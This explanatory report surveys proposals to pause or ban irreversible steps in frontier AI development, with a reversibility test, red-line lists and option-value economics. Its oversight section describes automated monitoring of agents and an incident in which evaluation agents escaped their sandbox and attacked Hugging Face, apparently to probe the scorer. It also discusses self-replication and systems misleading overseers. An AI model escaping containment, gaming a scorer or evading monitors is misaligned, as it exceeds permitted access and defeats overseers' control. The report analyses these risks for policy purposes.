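# Moratoria, registers and bans on irreversible steps in frontier AI development

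## What has been proposed, and by whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some of the people who build these models have proposed that developers temporarily or permanently stop taking steps whose effects nobody could later undo without unacceptable losses. The usual examples are letting AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, since no one can recall the copies.

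A moratorium, or pause, is a stop that ends when stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. "Halt" covers both. Campaigners and journalists do not always use the terms this way, and two signatories of one document have disagreed over whether it is a call for a ban.

### Making a frontier model

Development begins with pre-training. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network is trained to predict the next fragment, or token, in a very large body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader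 scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of recent models' skill at long, multi-step work comes from this stage.

Deployment is the stage when a developer puts a model to use. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Companies also use new models internally before any release, including for research on the next model, so a rule that applies only at public release would miss some of the steps that most worry supporters of a halt.

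Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is that pre-training compute equals about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the algorithm corrects it. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. If we assume, for illustration, that it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its pre-training compute would be 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

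Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, and because large runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. The proxy can become less accurate, however, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and because training compute excludes the computing power that a finished model uses to reason at length about a question.

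Few organisations can pay for the chips, electricity and staff that frontier AI development requires. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in 2023 that its proposals concerned "a very small pool of actors". FLI's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). The United States has the leading chip designers, the largest cloud companies and most of the investment. China has a large engineering workforce and strong state support, though US export controls have limited its access to the most advanced chips since 2022. Because development is so concentrated, a halt would need the agreement of only a few parties, but either state could defeat it by staying out.

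### Four instruments

A **voluntary norm** binds only the companies that publicly commit to it. A company that breaks its commitment risks little beyond its reputation, and it can also rewrite the commitment. Reviewers for FLI's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

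A **register** is an official list to which developers, or the owners of large computing clusters, must report by law. Those who fail to report face a fine or some other penalty. Registration doesn't stop any activity on its own, but it gives a government the information it would need to stop one later. Campaigners therefore tend to pair it with a licence, which makes an activity conditional on permission.

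A **national ban** binds everyone within one state's jurisdiction but has little power over laboratories abroad. Anyone who breaches it can face prosecution. The US bill of September 2026 would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

An **international agreement** binds the states that join it, and each must then bind its own companies through domestic law. No international police force enforces the agreement, so when a state breaks it, the others have to decide how to respond, whether by protest, sanctions or withdrawal.

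### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

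The signatories argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require greater confidence. They quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make a compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent auditors would check them. Other AI research would continue. The signatories listed human cloning, human germline modification and gain-of-function research as precedents, and FLI later added the halt to recombinant DNA experiments that preceded the 1975 Asilomar conference.

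FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and FLI's page now shows 31,810. Before FLI tightened its checks, some people maliciously added others' names to the list.

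Critics objected that nobody knew exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and that a pause might let other countries catch up. FLI replied that a compute threshold could define the line and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but conceded that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These replies are in tension, because if the safety work needs more than six months, the pause either ends before the work is done or lasts long enough to revive the worry about competitors. Fortune noted that the text also did not explain how verification would work.

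No laboratory paused. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, who then directed FLI, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He also pointed to new government activity over that year, including a US executive order, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed that act in 2021, so not much of the credit for it can go to the letter, and none of the three measures halted a training run. The Decoder reported in September 2023 that FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, blamed competition for the lack of a pause but still considered the letter a success because it had brought the dangers into mainstream discussion.

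Some signatories had expected no more than that. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that year, said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted his view on record. The same article named Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, among the letter's critics.

### The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

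Hinton did sign FLI's next major call, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks.

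Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Because the prohibition has stated conditions for ending, it is a moratorium in the sense defined above, but it would work as a ban if those conditions were never met. The text does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus, or how much support, and in which countries, would count as buy-in.

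The Statement's threshold is also harder to apply than the 2023 threshold. A developer can compare a planned training run with GPT-4's before starting, but it can confirm that a system outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks only after building it. Any law based on the Statement would therefore need an earlier and more measurable threshold.

The signatories were politically much more diverse than in 2023. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, along with the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI's page shows 134,015 signatures. FLI found only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI on the list, none of them from the companies' leadership. Of the eight developers' chief executives,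 only Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed.

FLI published a poll alongside the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives as its main result that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all. The pollster's report, FLI's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that this figure includes the 30% of respondents who wanted it never developed. Only about a third of respondents chose the conditional position that the Statement takes.

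Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", goes further beyond the data. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% include people with no settled view and people content to leave development to normal business processes. Majorities also considered several benefits good reasons to build superhuman AI, including solving major scientific challenges (67%). Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, many respondents must have backed both. The poll is decent evidence that Americans want more caution, but it only weakly indicates which policy they would choose.

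### Proposals from 2023 to December 2026

The target of the proposals moved from the size of a training run in 2023 to superintelligence by 2025. During 2026 more of the proposals dealt with AI systems that improve themselves. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 rules out designs that allow self-improvement, and Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) asks every country to halt it. The Center for AI Safety's well-known *Statement on AI Risk* asks only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and does not call for a halt.

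Support has also grown inside the laboratories, though for a milder request. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 laboratory employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development in case they are needed. Legislators have gone further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes British and American bills, and the American bill would make its ban on superintelligence permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The table also draws on the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) and Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

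| Date | Proposal | Instrument | Step to be stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Voluntary norm; government moratorium as fallback | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | None | None | Center for AI Safety |
| September 2023 | FLI's policy recommendations | Register of large computing resources; licences | Deploying powerful systems without a licence | Future of Life Institute |
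| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit | Voluntary norm | Developing or deploying a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | The companies' joint text |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | International agreement | Uses and behaviours for governments to agree on | The signatories' text |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition, legal form left open | Developing superintelligence | Hardin |
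| From late 2025 | Draft treaties by researchers | International agreement | Developing superintelligence | The published drafts |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Declaration of principles | Designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| July 2026 | Call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory safety testing | National regulation | None outright | Axios |
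| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | International framework, with US government backing | Frontier development at full speed, if slowing becomes necessary | Fortune |
| September 2026 | UK and US bills | National ban | Developing superintelligence | Perrigo |
| September 2026 | Declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Joint declaration of states | None named; AI must stay under human control | Aguirre |
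| September 2026 | FLI's demands to governments | National law, with licences | Recursive self-improvement | Aguirre |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's essay | Voluntary norm; proposed legal speed limit | Using a new frontier model in research on its successors for the first 14 days | Phillips |
| 30 November 2026 | Proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Shared safety standards | Passing a capability threshold without proven safeguards | Phillips |
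| 2 December 2026 | Senate speech by Bernie Sanders | National moratorium and ban | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Mint |

### The main camps

- **Prohibition.** Nobody should build superintelligence, at least until its safety is beyond serious dispute, and governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", as Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, put it.
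- **Coordinated slowing.** Development may continue, but the leading developers should be able to slow down together, because none of them can afford to do so alone, a point that signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" concede in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- **Regulation without slowing.** Governments should test and oversee frontier models while work on them goes ahead, so that society gets the benefits without delay and the worst risks come to light early.
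- **No restraint.** Delay and concentrated control are themselves dangerous, and the better protection is to put powerful AI in as many hands as possible, which was Mark Zuckerberg's argument for "personal superintelligence" in July 2026.

Some individuals fit in more than one camp. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei had all published calls to regulate frontier AI by mid-July 2026. Before the end of that month, Amodei had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman had told reporters that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

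## Deciding which steps cannot be undone

Halting any part of AI development has drawbacks, and a developer can correct many mistakes afterwards by retraining or withdrawing a model. A halt is therefore easiest to justify for irreversible steps. To identify them, one has to ask what obstacles there would be to undoing each step.

### A test in four parts

1. Can its makers recall it? This depends mainly on whether anyone else holds a copy.
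2. Can its makers still switch it off? They need control of the computers on which the system runs, and the system must not be able to prevent the shutdown.
3. Is there time to react? People have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm occurs.
4. Will economic or political dependence prevent reversal? A government may have the power to withdraw a system that hospitals, banks or armies rely on, and still find the price too high.

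Releasing a model can be easy to reverse. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals everywhere from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them, as the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reports. The government lifted the controls 19 days later. Anthropic could withdraw the models because they ran on servers it controlled. Few customers can have come to depend on them within three days, and withdrawing a model after years of use might be far harder.

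Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy of a model, independently of the others. With 10 copies, they have a 90% chance of deleting them all (0.99¹⁰). With 1,000 copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Copying that nobody could undo after a month may therefore be manageable on the first day, when fewer copies exist.

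A step can also be permanent without being harmful. Nobody can recall the published weights of a small, weak model, but releasing them has very few consequences. A step that cannot be undone is a candidate for a halt only if it could also do serious damage.

The table applies the four questions to six steps that supporters of a halt worry about. Its entries are judgements about the usual case.

| Step | Recall | Switching off | Time to react | Dependence |
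|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research with little human direction | Possible while the models stay on the developer's servers | Possible at first | Shrinks as research speeds up | Strong, because a company that stops may fall behind |
| Training a system stronger than its overseers | Possible before deployment | Uncertain if the system can mislead its overseers | Possibly short | Grows with use |
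| Releasing open weights | Impossible | Each user can stop only their own copies | Depends on what the model can do | Strong once businesses build on the model |
| Losing weights to theft | Nearly impossible | Impossible for the developer | Short, since the developer may not notice | Weak |
| An agent copying itself outside its makers' control | Possible only if someone finds every copy | Impossible for the makers alone | Short if copies spread quickly | Weak |
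| Publishing a key training method | Impossible | Does not apply | Longer, since others must still train a model | Strong once others adopt the method |

### Automated AI research

When AI systems do the research that produces their successors, people may no longer understand how the newest systems came about, which would leave them less able to correct those systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that securing, monitoring and shaping such systems would matter much more. A flaw in one model could pass into the next, and researchers who no longer did the work themselves would be less likely to notice it. The developer could still stop its machines and return to an earlier model if it noticed the problem in time and was willing to lose ground to its competitors.

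The most detailed public figures come from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype published by Anthropic in September 2026. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, an independent non-profit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as the level at which its model Claude "leads".

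Anthropic graded its research work from internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March, a minor discrepancy. More seriously, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot repeat the ratings without its records. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the rise is large enough that substantial rating errors would not erase it.

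The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For illustration, if the 26% were a share of working time, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its part instantly. If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

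Anthropic's statements about its pace fit this arithmetic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it again found no sustained doubling. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that AI help is equivalent to Anthropic's staff working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Redwood has low confidence in these numbers. Overall progress would speed up by less, because experiments need computing power as well as labour.

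These estimates are fairly reassuring about 2026 but much less so about how much warning people will get. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument Anthropic had made in February for models up to Opus 4.6. METR cautioned that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

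Sceptics deny that AI will ever fully automate its own improvement. Anthropic includes a version of this view as one of its three scenarios, in which progress flattens, perhaps because energy or chips run short. It considers this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. In the second scenario, which Anthropic says it is in now, humans keep control of the direction of development while efficiency continues to rise. The third is full recursive self-improvement. No obvious line separates the second scenario from the third, since developers can reduce human supervision one task at a time. A rule against automated research would therefore have to specify how much human direction must remain.

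### Losing oversight and the off switch

If a developer trains a system that is stronger than its overseers, the overseers may no longer be able to tell whether it is safe, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system that can recognise the test. They might still be able to switch the system off, but they would not reliably know when to do so.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show how much oversight already depends on machines. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or upwards of 21,000 in the month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human. This is a sensible use of scarce human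 attention as long as the monitors are reliable. If the agents became much more capable than the monitors, a low rate of blocked actions could mean either good behaviour or undetected bad behaviour.

If an agent copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, the developer could no longer shut it down alone. The copies would still need hardware, so cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines could shut some of them down.

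The best-known incident of 2026 did not go that far. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

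The incident was reversible in the sense that matters most here, because OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew about them. The delay is more worrying, because OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only a week after the attack ended. Agents that had used that week to set up working copies elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, considers such incidents ordinary engineering failures. He calls them "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

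Other critics objected to how people described the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a widely read account of "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed a rebuttal by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and concluded that developers must massively improve their evaluations and sandboxes, but he thought Patel's language was dangerously misleading.

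The engineering reading fits METR's finding about the scorer and does not require attributing a will to the agents. But it bears much more on how likely an escape is than on whether anyone could reverse one, because a leak that good design would have prevented can still be permanent. LeCun also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, better sandboxes are the correct remedy, but there is little reason to expect every laboratory to build them in time.

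### Weights and methods that leave the laboratory

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model, and it also loses control over the safeguards, because anyone with a copy can alter the model. Berliner Zeitung reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos quickly found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across all common operating systems and browsers. If the weights of such a model had been public in June, the Commerce Department's order would have achieved almost nothing.

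A developer can provide some protection before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model to produce 16 working viruses that do not exist in nature and infect only bacteria. According to Berliner Zeitung, the only reason the model could not design human pathogens was that the researchers had excluded data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This protection is weaker when a model's weights are open, since anyone who has the missing data can train the model further on it.

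Defenders of open weights argue that wide access is worth the risk, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he warned against concentrated control. They do not generally claim that they can recall a release. How much one release adds to the danger depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. On Arena, people vote between models' answers, and each model receives an Elo rating, as in chess.

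The percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. With the leader at 1,503, a gap of 3.3% is about 50 points, which the standard Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)), converts into an expected win rate of about 57% for the closed model. By this measure the gap has widened but is still small. Elo scores reflect voters' preferences, so they may miss a larger gap in dangerous skills such as hacking. They also do not show how many months open models take to catch up. A regulator would most want to know this delay, because it indicates how long a newly discovered danger remains confined to models that someone can still withdraw.

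A short lag can support arguments for and against restrictions. Opponents can argue that withholding one model achieves little if an equivalent appears soon afterwards. Supporters can argue that, unless governments act before release, any dangerous capability at the frontier will soon exist in copies that cannot be recalled.

Theft has the same permanent effect, but the developer does not choose when it happens and may not know that it has. A thief also has reasons to keep the model private, so fewer people may obtain it. People disagree mainly about how likely theft is, and LeCun's low opinion of the laboratories' security suggests that the likelihood is not small.

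Publishing a key training method is harder to undo than releasing a file, because people remember ideas and build on them. It is less immediately dangerous, because readers still need chips, data and skilled staff to turn the method into a model, which gives governments some time to respond. The main harm is losing the protection that scarce computing power provided. A more efficient method lets more developers reach a given capability, and it can bring dangerous models below a legal compute threshold. Those who favour publication can reply that other teams would probably have found the method anyway, and that outside scientists can check only what they can read. The first argument is stronger for small improvements, which many teams discover independently, than for a breakthrough.

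### Two lists of red lines

A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that is to be forbidden everywhere. Scientists from China and the West drew up an influential early list in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, a list the scientists called non-exhaustive. They presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

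The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, followed in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines but do not endorse any particular ones. The organisers offer examples, which the table lists as of July 2026.

| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing | Examples from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and improvement | No AI able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | No AI capable of replicating or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation |
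| Power and control | No AI actions that unduly increase its own power and influence | No AI that people cannot terminate immediately if they lose meaningful control of it |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial help with designing them | No deployment of AI that facilitates their development |
| Cyberattacks | No AI able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | No uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |
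| Deception | No AI able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | No AI that deceives users into believing it is human |
| Human uses of AI | None | No AI control of nuclear launches, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, mass manipulation by superhuman persuasion, or sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children |

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many people signed both documents, but the two lists work differently. Three of the Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross them during training, before anyone uses the system. These lines catch the danger early, but the developer may learn that it has crossed one only after building the system. The Beijing scientists therefore put the burden of proof on developers, and at a later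 meeting in Venice they asked that developers demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records. Many of the Global Call's examples apply only at deployment or use. A government can usually end a harmful use, such as mass surveillance, if it has the will, but it cannot recall a model that has been copied.

Autonomous replication and self-improvement appear on both lists and come closest to the irreversible steps discussed above. Anthropic's research in August 2026 did not cross the Beijing line as written, because humans still supervised it. The Global Call's organisers cite forecasts from Google DeepMind's 2024 safety evaluations that AI might be able to replicate autonomously on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027.

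Neither list contains an outright ban on publishing weights or training methods. Read strictly, though, the Global Call's termination example could forbid the release of any open weights, even harmless ones, because nobody can immediately shut down every copy of an open model. The signatories probably don't all read it this way, since they include the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes model weights.

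The Beijing scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In a sample week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety, and about 12% of the computing power used for research by AI itself. Both shares are far below a third, although computing power is not the same as budget, and when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

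Participants in later meetings agreed more on which areas of risk to address than on what the rules should be. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven, including control of critical infrastructure, but cautions that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". Diplomats would still have to settle the details of the rules.

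### The deadline of end-2026

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December 2026. The September declaration by 22 countries does not name any step to be stopped. Some narrower commitments exist, but they predate the call. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in 2021 all 193 UNESCO member states accepted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring.

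The organisers' plan was more modest than the call. They hoped that by the end of the year either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. Transformer had predicted in September 2025 that the call was unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct.

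Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples, show how slowly governments move even on a line they have discussed for years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for opening negotiations on such weapons, and seven countries proposed opening them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that a week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Activists accused military powers including Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

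## Deciding whether a halt is worth its cost

A halt delays the benefits of AI along with its dangers, so the irreversibility of a step does not by itself settle whether to take it. The decision also depends on how likely and how bad the worst outcome is, and on what people would learn and lose by waiting. Economists studying land use worked out how to combine these considerations in the 1970s.

### The value of keeping a choice open

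Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. A government that builds on the land cannot restore it after learning that the wilderness was worth more, whereas a government that preserves the land can still build later. Preservation therefore has an additional value, because it leaves the government free to act on what it learns. Economists call this quasi-option value, an idea that Claude Henry also developed in 1974. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and the delay brings new information. It does not require risk aversion.

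Suppose that a step in AI development has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case society gains 10 units, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, in which case it loses 60. The expected value of going ahead now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so a simple cost-benefit comparison favours it. Now suppose that the government can wait a year, which cuts the gain to 9. If the danger is real, research during that year reveals it with probability *d*, in which case the government cancels the step and society gains and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 60 = 2.1 + 6*d*, so waiting is better only if *d* is greater than 0.15.

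The result is sensitive to each number. If the delay cuts the gain to 8 instead of 9, *d* must exceed 0.3. If the gain stays at 9 but the research raises a false alarm about one safe step in five, and the government cancels those steps too, *d* must exceed 0.42. If people could repair most of the damage, so that the loss from a disaster was 5 instead of 60, going ahead would be worth 8.5 and waiting at most 8.1, so no amount of learning would justify the delay.

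The calculation also holds only if nobody else takes the step in the meantime. Suppose a rival country goes ahead during the wait with probability *r*, leaving the waiting country with only +1 because it shares the danger but gets less of the gain. If research is certain to reveal a real danger (*d* = 1), waiting is worth 8.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*, which exceeds 3 only while *r* is below about 0.72. If research is less informative, *r* must be lower still for waiting to be the better choice.

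| Chance that waiting reveals a real danger (*d*) | Waiting is better while *r* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can discover a danger only by taking the step, or a smaller version of it, *d* is close to zero during a wait, and a cautious trial may be better than a halt. Much of the disagreement about halting AI is about whether this assumption holds.

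### How quickly to adopt a technology that may prove harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at an unknown time, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming.

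A planner should let a sector switch when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right side, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how soon it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The term in brackets is the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology forever, which depends on the damage δ, the two growth rates *g* and the rate ρ at which society discounts the future.

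In the numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The estimated chance of a disaster falls slowly, to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

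In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. When growth is fast, a short delay also gives up a smaller share of total future benefits. By their formula, the faster technology enters its first sector after about 9 years instead of 18, but reaches the most dangerous sectors later. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

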